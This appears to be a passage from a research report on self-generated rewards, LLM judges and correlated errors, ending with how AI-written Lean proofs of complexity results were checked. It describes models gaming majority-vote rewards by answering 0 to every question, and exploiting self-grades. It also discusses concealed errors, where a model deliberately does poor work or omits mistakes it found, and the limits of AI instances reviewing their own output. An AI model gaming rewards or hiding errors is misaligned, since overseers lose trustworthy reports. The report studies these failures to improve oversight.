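Other methods repeat the process continuously, with a reward that the model generates at every step. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases this reward on a majority vote. The model writes 64 responses to a question, and each response earns 1 if it gives the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The votes change as the model trains. The researchers trained models on benchmark questions without using the correct answers.

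In the first results, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on the science questions in GPQA. The trained model's single attempts also became more accurate than the original model's majority vote. Training that only made the most common answer to each question more likely could at best match that vote, so some of the improvement must have carried over between questions.

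*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses self-certainty, the confidence score that Kang and colleagues developed for choosing among responses. Its method, Intuitor, rewards each response for having a higher self-certainty than the model's other responses to the same question. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training on the same mathematics problems with different rewards. CRUXEval tests reasoning about code.

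| Source of the reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Known correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Both of the model's own signals came close to known answers in mathematics, and self-certainty did better on code.

Some of these gains may have little to do with reasoning. Intuitor raised the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 9.0% to 53.0%, but the model often wrote gibberish before training, so the training partly taught it to produce readable answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* cites earlier work that attributes the early gains from such rewards to learning the right output format.

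### Surer without being more accurate

Suppose the earlier example of training towards a wrong majority answer continues for several rounds. The wrong answer again starts with a probability of 0.45 and the correct one with 0.30, and each round multiplies the majority answer's weight by four. A response earns a reward of 1 whenever it agrees with the majority, so the average reward equals the majority answer's probability.

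| Rounds of training | Average reward | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.93 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1% |

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Someone who watched only the reward would see steady improvement in either case.

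This process can make a model certain of a wrong answer to one question, but it can't explain a collapse in overall accuracy. If it acted on each question separately, overall accuracy would settle near the original model's voting accuracy. Accuracy can fall much lower because a model can also earn full reward by giving the same answer to every question.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy on separate tests at first rose about as fast as it did in training with known answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text, followed by a final answer that barely depended on the question.

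A model's reasoning can stay correct for a while after its final answers have gone wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after 846 steps of training on science questions with a majority-vote reward. Asked how much sugar a solution needed, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a question about a spinning wheel. All its responses agreed on 0, so they earned the full reward.

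### How widespread the collapse is

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tested five such rewards on Qwen3-1.7B, also with the DAPO problems. All five raised accuracy and then lowered it. Accuracy fell most slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, and the two rewards for low uncertainty led the model to repeat itself. Adjusting the training settings delayed the decline, but even with the most stable combination of settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

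The same study trained the model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for certainty. On 22 of them, the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. On the other three, training changed whether its preferred answer was correct.

Accuracy stayed stable for 600 steps when the training set had 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed with sets of 512 or more. Training on 32 problems improved results on other tests even when the majority answer was wrong for almost all of the 32. The researchers suggest that the model memorises the answers to a small set without changing its general behaviour. In support of this, they found that its output probabilities stayed closer to the original model's when the set was small. This may be why training on a small benchmark, as in the TTRL experiments, has looked safer than training on a large collection.

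### Why wrong votes can still teach the right thing

Surprisingly, training on wrong majority answers sometimes helps. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation based on how training combines many problems. Training computes a change to the model's internal numbers for each problem in a batch, then applies the sum. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the resulting change in the model's output on that problem.

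Errors that point in unrelated directions therefore largely cancel. Suppose each of 256 problems contributes one unit in a shared useful direction and three units of error in a random direction. The useful parts add up to 256. The errors add up to only about 3 × 16 = 48, because their total grows with the square root of the number of problems. If all the errors pointed the same way, they would add up to 768, three times the useful total.

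Wilson and colleagues compared how training on majority votes and training on known answers would change five models with up to 8 billion parameters. After they corrected for sampling noise, the two changes pointed in the same direction within the margin of error. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the overall change still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

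They also deliberately corrupted the right-or-wrong labels. Reversing up to 30% of them at random left the direction unchanged, but reversing the same share by a rule that targeted the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones destroyed it. The harm therefore depended more on whether the errors shared a pattern than on how many there were.

This account fits both the early gains and the collapse. A model's scattered mistakes cancel out, but a habit such as answering 0 to everything pushes the model in the same direction on every problem. Wilson and colleagues did not test that link directly, and they measured agreement only for single steps of training. Over a full run, the model trained on known answers still ended with more accurate majority votes on separate problems.

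### Remedies

Stopping training before the collapse preserves most of the gain. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop, which brings back an outside verifier, but only for that decision.

Several remedies change the reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) has the model answer both the original question and a rephrased version. On three Qwen models, voting accuracy stayed stable with this method but fell sharply with plain majority-vote training. Rephrasing makes it harder for a model to earn reward from an accident of wording, but a model with a misconception can still give the same wrong answer to both versions. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a majority vote discards useful information about less common answers, and bases the reward on the whole distribution of answers.

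Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, address the errors that arise when a limited number of votes misses the model's most likely answer by chance. Their method changes the model less on questions where the votes are split. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of the 30 combinations of five models and six benchmarks. It does not try to correct the model when its most likely answer is wrong.

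An outside check can catch such errors. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check answers before the vote, so that a popular wrong answer doesn't keep gaining support. Using this method on a new task requires a suitable tool.

A model's explicit verdicts on its own answers may also remain useful as a reward for longer than votes or certainty. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model graded its own solutions, and the grades served as the reward. Around step 200 the grades became less accurate as the model found ways to exploit them, but they then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B went from just over 60% correct to more than 80%. The version without instruction tuning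 succeeded with only one of two grading prompts.

Checking a Countdown solution takes only simple arithmetic, which makes the game a favourable case for training a model to check itself. Nobody has yet shown that the same training stays stable where checking is almost as hard as solving, as with a long proof or an essay. DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closest for proofs, but its grader was first trained on human scores, and the published results don't show how many rounds the training could continue without new ones.

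## Experiments that replace the model's own judgement with another's

A model that checks its own work uses much the same knowledge to judge an answer as it used to produce it. Repeated grading does not remove the errors it makes consistently, but a different model may not share them. Researchers test how much a different judge helps by giving the same answers or claims to several judges and comparing their verdicts.

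### Measuring what a judge adds

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models as both solvers and judges. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The nine benchmarks were GSM8K, AIME, four multiple-choice tests of everyday and academic knowledge, and three kinds of generated puzzle: Sudoku, matrix multiplication and small logic formulas. Each judge read a problem and a solver's answer, reasoned in writing, and then marked the answer correct or incorrect.

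Suppose a system keeps sampling answers from the solver until the judge accepts one. Lu and colleagues score each pairing of solver and judge by its verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − solver's unaided accuracy

If the solver's accuracy is a, and the judge accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, then

share of accepted answers that are correct = a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × f)

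If a solver gets 60 of 100 answers right, a lenient judge that accepts 95% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones will accept 57 right and 20 wrong. That raises the share of right answers from 60% to 74%, a gain of 14 points. A stricter judge that accepts 75% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones will accept 45 right and 8 wrong. That raises the share to 85%, a gain of 25 points. Both judges give the correct verdict on 77 of the 100 answers, so equally accurate judges can help by different amounts. However, the stricter judge accepts only 53% of answers, so the solver has to make more attempts.

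The formula pools all the problems in a benchmark, which can make resampling look better than it is. Suppose a solver always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest. With the lenient judge, the formula gives a gain of about 16 points, but resampling can't change any result. A system could gain the 16 points only if it were allowed to decline to answer when the judge rejects its first attempt.

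Lu and colleagues compared verifier gain with the improvement from actual resampling for 144 pairings. Pairings with a higher verifier gain improved more, and the relationship was stronger with ten attempts than with three. This supports using verifier gain to rank pairings, but it does not show that the predicted gains are the right size.

### Judging oneself, one's family and others

Models gained least from judging their own answers. Judging answers from other models in the same family gave slightly larger gains, and judging answers from other families gave the largest. The pattern was clearest for the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which gained minimally from judging their own answers. The older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained more from doing so.

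Models that were better at solving problems gave more accurate verdicts overall. But they were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen models before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason at length. After post-training, the models were much better at solving problems and better at judging other families' answers, but they gained less from judging their own answers.

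To test whether resemblance explains this, Lu and colleagues used a small network to turn each solution into a list of numbers that represents its content, then measured how similar two models' solutions to the same problems were. The judge accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more alike. Across families, the gain fell as similarity rose, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

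The four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces, so a pairing of DeepSeek with Qwen2.5 counts as cross-family even though both come from Qwen.

A larger problem is that the averages for self-judging and cross-family judging come from different solvers. A strong model that judges itself is judging a strong solver, but many of the solvers it judges from other families are weaker. A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points from any judge, while one that is right half the time can gain up to 50. Some of the apparent benefit of an independent judge may therefore come from the weaker solvers' greater room for improvement.

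Strong solvers also make errors that are harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to more than 4,000 problems. Judges rejected a much smaller share of wrong answers when the solver was stronger. As a result, filtering answers with GPT-4o reduced the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model's lead over the 9-billion-parameter version by 76%. A strong model that judges itself faces these harder errors, so it could accept more of them even if it had no bias towards its own reasoning.

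### Models that have already checked

Lu and colleagues suggest that the gains from self-verification may also be small because a reasoning model already checks its work while solving the problem, which leaves little for a second check to find. They searched the solvers' outputs for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

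The match with the gains is suggestive, but the measure is crude because a single "wait" counts as a check and a long trace has more chances to contain one. The comparison also covers four model families that differ in many other ways. Both explanations could be true, since the errors left after a model's first check are the ones it judged correct.

Reasoning models could still benefit from judging their own answers under either explanation. Lu and colleagues' judges saw one answer at a time. GPT-OSS-20B, also a reasoning model, chose more accurately when it compared several of its own candidate answers at once.

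### The same wrong answers before six judges

A cleaner test gives every judge the same wrong answers and separates three effects: some judges are lenient with all answers, some solvers make convincing errors, and some judges may be especially lenient with their own answers. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six in a new conversation, without being told which model had written them.

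All six judges were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models. After adjusting for the other two effects, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the judge had produced it. A judge that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

This can be explained without favouritism. When Jin and colleagues hid a wrong answer from the model and had it solve the problem again, the new answer repeated or matched the error 79% of the time. The model seems to misread the image in the same way whether it is solving or judging.

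A model can judge its own answers better when it is asked a narrower question. In Jin and colleagues' method, the model identifies a visible detail that would separate its answer from an alternative, then looks for that detail in a new call that shows neither answer. On average, the model accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than with the best method that solved the problem again. The same model may therefore provide some of the benefit of an independent judge if the check requires different evidence.

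Whether a model corrects an error also depends on where the error appears to come from. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented the same errors either as part of the model's own output or as someone else's. On average, models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the errors came from outside. Judging in a separate call should avoid some of this problem, but Jin and colleagues used separate calls and still found that models accepted more of their own errors.

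### Preferring one's own writing

An earlier paper, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), found a similar bias in a task with no single right answer. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, and each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities that the model gave to its own summary.

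For any two models, these preferences added up to more than 1. If both judges had responded only to quality and agreed about it, the preferences would have added up to exactly 1, such as 0.6 for one model's summaries and 0.4 for the other's. The excess is therefore evidence of self-preference, even without human ratings.

The models could also recognise their own work to some extent. GPT-4 distinguished its summaries from those of people and the other two models with 73.5% accuracy. Training on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and across the trained models, self-preference rose in proportion to self-recognition. Panickssery and colleagues caution that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. Reversing the order of the summaries changed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time.

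A model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounted for this by subtracting a separate, trusted quality assessment from the judge's score for its own response. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that much of stronger models' self-preference was justified. But when stronger models were wrong, they were more likely than weaker ones to favour their own answers. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this harmful preference.

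### How alike models' mistakes are

Using another model as the judge helps less if that model makes the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this likeness on multiple-choice questions:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement here is the probability that two models would choose the same option, so two models that choose different wrong answers count as disagreeing. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time on ten-option questions. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 81% of questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.47.

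Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models tended to resemble the judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

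Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose with accuracy among 130 models, even between models from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, the rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on one leaderboard, the average rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. For 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Sharing a developer or an underlying design raised the rate by two to eight percentage points. The rate also rose with the models' accuracy, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and designs.

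Errors in the answer key could exaggerate this trend, because every accurate model will disagree with a wrong key in the same way, but they are unlikely to explain most of it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied 15 small models that estimated unknown quantities. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the reference answers, and removing those questions changed the average error on a question by about 5%. The models' errors remained strongly correlated, and models from the same family were not measurably more alike than others.

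Recent models still get some of the same problems wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 problems from MATH-500. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, so choosing among their answers could not solve any of those.

### Panels of judges

Shared mistakes also limit what a panel of judges can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

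effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

With nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Kohli defined the right answer as the most common choice among 100 people, so some of these errors are disagreements about ambiguous sentences. But on the items where people mostly agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

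Adding judges can make the accepted answers less reliable. Suppose one judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, while a majority vote of several judges accepts 88% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers has grown by a larger factor, so if half of the candidates are right, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 67% to 65%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proved the general condition for this and found that real judges met it on MATH-500 but not on GPQA. On MATH-500, at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers.

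Models' errors overlap less on other tasks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 to check whether AI agents' work met written requirements. The judges' errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Some judges added requirements of their own while others accepted partial work, so their errors came partly from differences in strictness. Mathematics leaves less room for such differences, which may be why errors overlap more there.

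### When two judges accept the same false claim

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked how much a lower correlation helps. They gave 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, the same claims from five existing datasets. False agreement occurs when two models accept the same false claim.

The formula for its rate follows from the definition of correlation. For a false claim, let E₁ be 1 if the first judge accepts it and 0 if not, and define E₂ in the same way for the second judge. Their averages are the judges' error rates, p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both judges accept the claim, so its average is the rate of false agreement. The covariance of the two errors is

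covariance = false agreement − p₁p₂

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations. The variance of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is p(1 − p), so each standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent judges would have by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. For error rates of 10% and 5%, the first term is 0.5% and the square root is 0.065.

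| First judge's error rate | Second judge's error rate | Correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.26 | 2.2% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% |
| 10% | 8% | 0.26 | 2.9% |

At the maximum, the first judge makes every error that the second makes. The last row shows how a less accurate judge can cancel the benefit of independence. Reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers false agreement from 2.9% to 2.2%, but if the more independent judge has an error rate of 8% instead of 5%, false agreement returns to 2.9%.

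### What changing the family achieved

Gorbett and colleagues measured each model's judgement by the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true, and by two kinds of probe trained on its internal state. A mass-mean probe scores a claim along the line between the average states for true and false claims. A logistic probe is the kind of classifier that Zhang and colleagues used to stop reasoning early. The family comparison used the probes.

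| Reading | Correlation: same family | Correlation: different families | False agreement: same family | False agreement: different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean probe | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

The errors became less correlated with either probe, but false agreement fell by less than a percentage point with one probe and rose with the other. One reason is that two of the five families had only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average and appeared only in cross-family pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, changing family still reduced the correlation, while false agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with the mass-mean probe and stayed at 8.4% with the logistic one. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models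 came from different families.

Correlated errors accounted for about half of the false agreement in this study, where the average error rates were around 20%. In the example with rates of 10% and 5%, they account for about 80%, because the overlap expected by chance shrinks faster than the overlap due to correlation as error rates fall. Independence could therefore matter more, in relative terms, for more accurate judges.

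### A consistency check without an answer key

An operator who lacks the right answers can't measure false agreement directly. Gorbett and colleagues show how to find part of it by pairing each claim with another so that exactly one of the two is true. An example is "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A judge that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two judges that both do this share an error, and the operator can detect it without knowing which claim is true. The proportion of pairs on which this happens is therefore a lower limit on false agreement.

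Suppose two judges read 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, and the check detects these. In the other four, both reject the true claim, so their verdicts are consistent and look exactly like a correct agreement. The check therefore gives a minimum of 6%, while the real rate is 10%.

No check that uses only these verdicts could find the other four. If the true and false claims in a pair were swapped, the same verdicts would be a correct agreement rather than a shared error. Vote counts also can't distinguish a shared error from a correct agreement.

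With the models' "Yes" probabilities, the check detected 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from the models' tendency to say yes to everything, which produces contradictions. After the researchers adjusted the acceptance threshold to remove that tendency, the range was 30% to 78%. For the probes, which had learned from both claims in each pair, the range was 5% to 39% on three of the four datasets. A judge trained to be consistent contradicts itself less but can still make the same errors, so the check detects less false agreement when the judges appear more reliable.

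The check also depends on well-formed pairs. If both claims are true, two judges can correctly accept both, and the check will report an error that doesn't exist.

The probes' confidence can help locate some of the remaining errors. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes accepted by how close the less certain probe was to rejecting them. Among the 10% closest to rejection, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all accepted claims. Checking those claims first would help human reviewers find more of the errors, but the other accepted claims could still be false.

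### Why the two studies differ

Lu and colleagues found clear benefits from changing the judge, while Gorbett and colleagues found that changing the model family achieved little. The difference comes largely from what the models were judging. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, one of the models had produced the answer. A solver has already found its wrong answer plausible enough to give, so it is likely to find it plausible again as a judge. Gorbett and colleagues removed this effect by using claims that neither model had produced. They also always paired two different models, so their design can't measure the effect of a model judging itself.

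Other studies with fixed questions support the smaller family effect. Kohli found that errors had an average correlation of 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them. Chen found correlations of 0.53 and 0.46 on a mixture of benchmarks, and 0.40 and 0.38 on the harder MMLU-Pro. These differences are small compared with the change that Jin and colleagues found when a model judged its own errors instead of another's. Using a different model may therefore help a lot, even if choosing one from another family adds little.

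The two studies also report different quantities. False agreement is a share of all false claims, while verifier gain depends on how often the judge accepts an answer when the solver is wrong. In the earlier example, false agreement falls by only 0.7 percentage points, from 2.9% to 2.2%. But if the judge with the 10% error rate were the solver, the share of its errors that the other judge misses would fall from 29% to 22%.

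Finally, Lu and colleagues' judges reasoned in writing, whereas Gorbett and colleagues took their readings without it. Written reasoning might bring out differences between models, but in Kohli's experiment it raised the average error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Gorbett and colleagues say that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output, but they did not test this. They recommend choosing a judge by measuring its accuracy and shared errors on examples like those it will face, rather than by its model family.

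## Whether a model's own check can serve as oversight

Most of the experiments so far measure how much a check raises the share of right answers. But the purpose of oversight is to let the people responsible for a system learn of harmful errors early enough to stop or repair them, so it matters which errors get past the check as well as how many. A check can raise average accuracy by removing thousands of small mistakes and still miss the few that hurt someone.

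### Three kinds of error

A slip is an error that a model makes on some attempts but not others. A model that normally multiplies 3 by 7 correctly may occasionally write 27. It will probably detect the error when it checks the line again, and each further check is another chance to detect it.

A blind spot is an error the model makes consistently, such as the assumption in the HMMT problem that all three numbers were greater than 1. The grading experiments showed that repeating the check adds little. A second model may have the same blind spot. Gorbett and colleagues found that as many as 37% of the claims two models both accepted were false. Exposing a blind spot usually takes evidence that doesn't come from the model's own beliefs, such as the result of running a program.

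A concealed error is one that the model could report but doesn't, because its training or instructions favour silence. The model may have deliberately done poor work, or found a mistake and left it out of its summary. Making the model better at finding errors doesn't help here, because it can still omit what it finds from its verdict.

Slips, blind spots and concealment each need a different test. A researcher can find slips by repeating a task, because the answers vary, and blind spots by comparing answers with an independent source. To look for concealment, the researcher can keep the task the same and change only the model's apparent reason for doing it badly.

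Suppose a system makes 100 errors, and its self-check catches 80% of the slips, 10% of the blind spots and none of the concealed errors. A second self-check then catches 80% of the remaining slips and nothing else.

| Kind of error | Before checking | After one self-check | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 60 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Blind spots | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Concealed errors | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 49 | 39.4 |
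| Share that are not slips | 40% | 76% | 94% |

In this invented case, the first check halves the number of errors, which would look excellent on a benchmark. It also changes the mix of errors, so an error that a reader finds in a checked answer is probably of a kind that more self-checking won't remove.

### A result that nobody could confirm by testing

In October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis. Researchers had relied on this 1999 conjecture to show that many problems have no fast algorithm. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume it or something stronger.

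ETH concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The input is a set of n variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three variables. The task is to find out whether some setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. According to ETH, no algorithm can do better than 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of the new algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out a factor that grows much more slowly, it is

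2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

The O stands for an unknown constant multiplier. ETH is false if the exponent divided by n eventually falls below every fixed positive c.

OpenAI wrote its proof both as a paper and in Lean. The Lean version proves a slightly slower running time, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. The table compares the two running times, with the unknown constant set to 1 and logarithms in base 2.

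| Number of variables, n | Exponent ÷ n, paper | Exponent ÷ n, OpenAI's Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2^16 = 65,536 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 2^256 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| 2^65,536 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 2^1,048,576 | 0.02 | 0.39 |

Both columns shrink towards zero, so both running times disprove ETH. But they shrink too slowly for timing the algorithm to confirm the result. Even 2^16 variables would take about 2^65,536 steps, far more than any computer could perform. The proof is the only evidence for the running time, so confidence in the result depends on how well people and programs can check the proof.

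### What Lean checks

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean performs that check. If its core program has no bug, it rejects any invalid step in a proof's logic, whether the step came from a slip, a misconception or an attempt to deceive.

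Formalizing a proof in Lean can also expose a gap that its author overlooked. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes a mathematician who rebuilt a sixty-page argument in Lean on a reviewer's advice. Large parts passed, but one step did not. To continue, the mathematician had to write down the missing claim as a separate assumption, and could then see that the manuscript contained no proof of it. Lean required the claim to be proved or assumed, but it did not point out the mistake as a referee would.

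Lean can't check whether the theorem in the file is the one its author meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses its type of natural numbers, which includes zero. Setting a, b and c to zero then gives a solution, so the formal statement is false.

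This misstatement would do little harm, because nobody could prove it. A misstatement is dangerous when it is easier to prove than the intended theorem. For example, if an author mistakenly required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no numbers would meet the conditions, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

A Lean file can also correctly prove something less than the paper's main theorem. In October OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 results with code and finds that for about 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. In one case the code proves Corollary 5.4, an impressive result but not the 1960 conjecture that the paper settles. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" may assume that the main theorem was checked.

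### Who compared the statement with the paper

Anthropic's model found its algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites the resulting paper with the model, Claude, as its author. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the paper's description of its Lean proof as "written by AI models and reviewed by other instances of the same models". AI models also compared the Lean proof with the printed one. According to the notes published with the code, no machine can make this comparison, and the file with the formal statement is kept short so that a person can read it, but Anthropic knew of nobody who had read it when it wrote the paper.

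This comparison is a self-check as this report uses the term. A fresh instance has a good chance of catching a slip, such as a missing condition or a reversed inequality. It is less likely to catch an error that arises because the model misunderstands how computer scientists measure running time, since it would apply the same misunderstanding to both documents. One success on a short statement doesn't show how often such comparisons fail.

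Sometimes a program can compare the statements. Anthropic's models also wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, already had a statement of the theorem that people had checked, and Anthropic reports that a program confirmed that the two statements match. The same approach worked for the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician at Anthropic proved with Claude in November 2026 in about 17 million lines. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified within a day that the code proves Mathlib's statement.

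For ETH, people still had to judge whether the definition in Lean matches the one in textbooks. Elsewhere the definitions can be long. Buzzard describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he knows of nobody who claims to have checked all the crucial ones. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This argument is reasonable, but it protects less against definitions that make the theorem too easy to prove.

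### What outside readers added

Novaknown describes two volunteers who worked on the ETH proofs and posted their findings on the blog of three complexity theorists studying the result. Totó Busnello read both companies' formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers. Carlos Toledo noticed that the Lean proofs count steps on a simplified theoretical machine, while the papers give running times for a model of an ordinary computer and connect the two only informally. By November 6, Toledo had reported checks that close this gap for both companies. Claude agents wrote the connecting proof, and some steps remain in prose. Toledo notes that a reviewing agent's approval is not the same as human approval.

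Other researchers found new proofs. Fortnow recommends starting with Ryan O'Donnell's version, which gives up some speed for simplicity. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass went further with an 18-page elementary proof. In their account, quoted in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026), they used ChatGPT extensively to explore the problem and formalise sketches, but the main ideas were their own. Unlike a review of the first proof, a short new proof supports the conclusion even if the first contains an error that every reviewer missed.

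| Layer | Who or what did it | What it can catch | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of the proof | Lean | Any invalid step | Whether the theorem is the intended one |
| Lean proof against paper | Instances of Anthropic's models | Slips in translation | Misunderstandings that the instances share |
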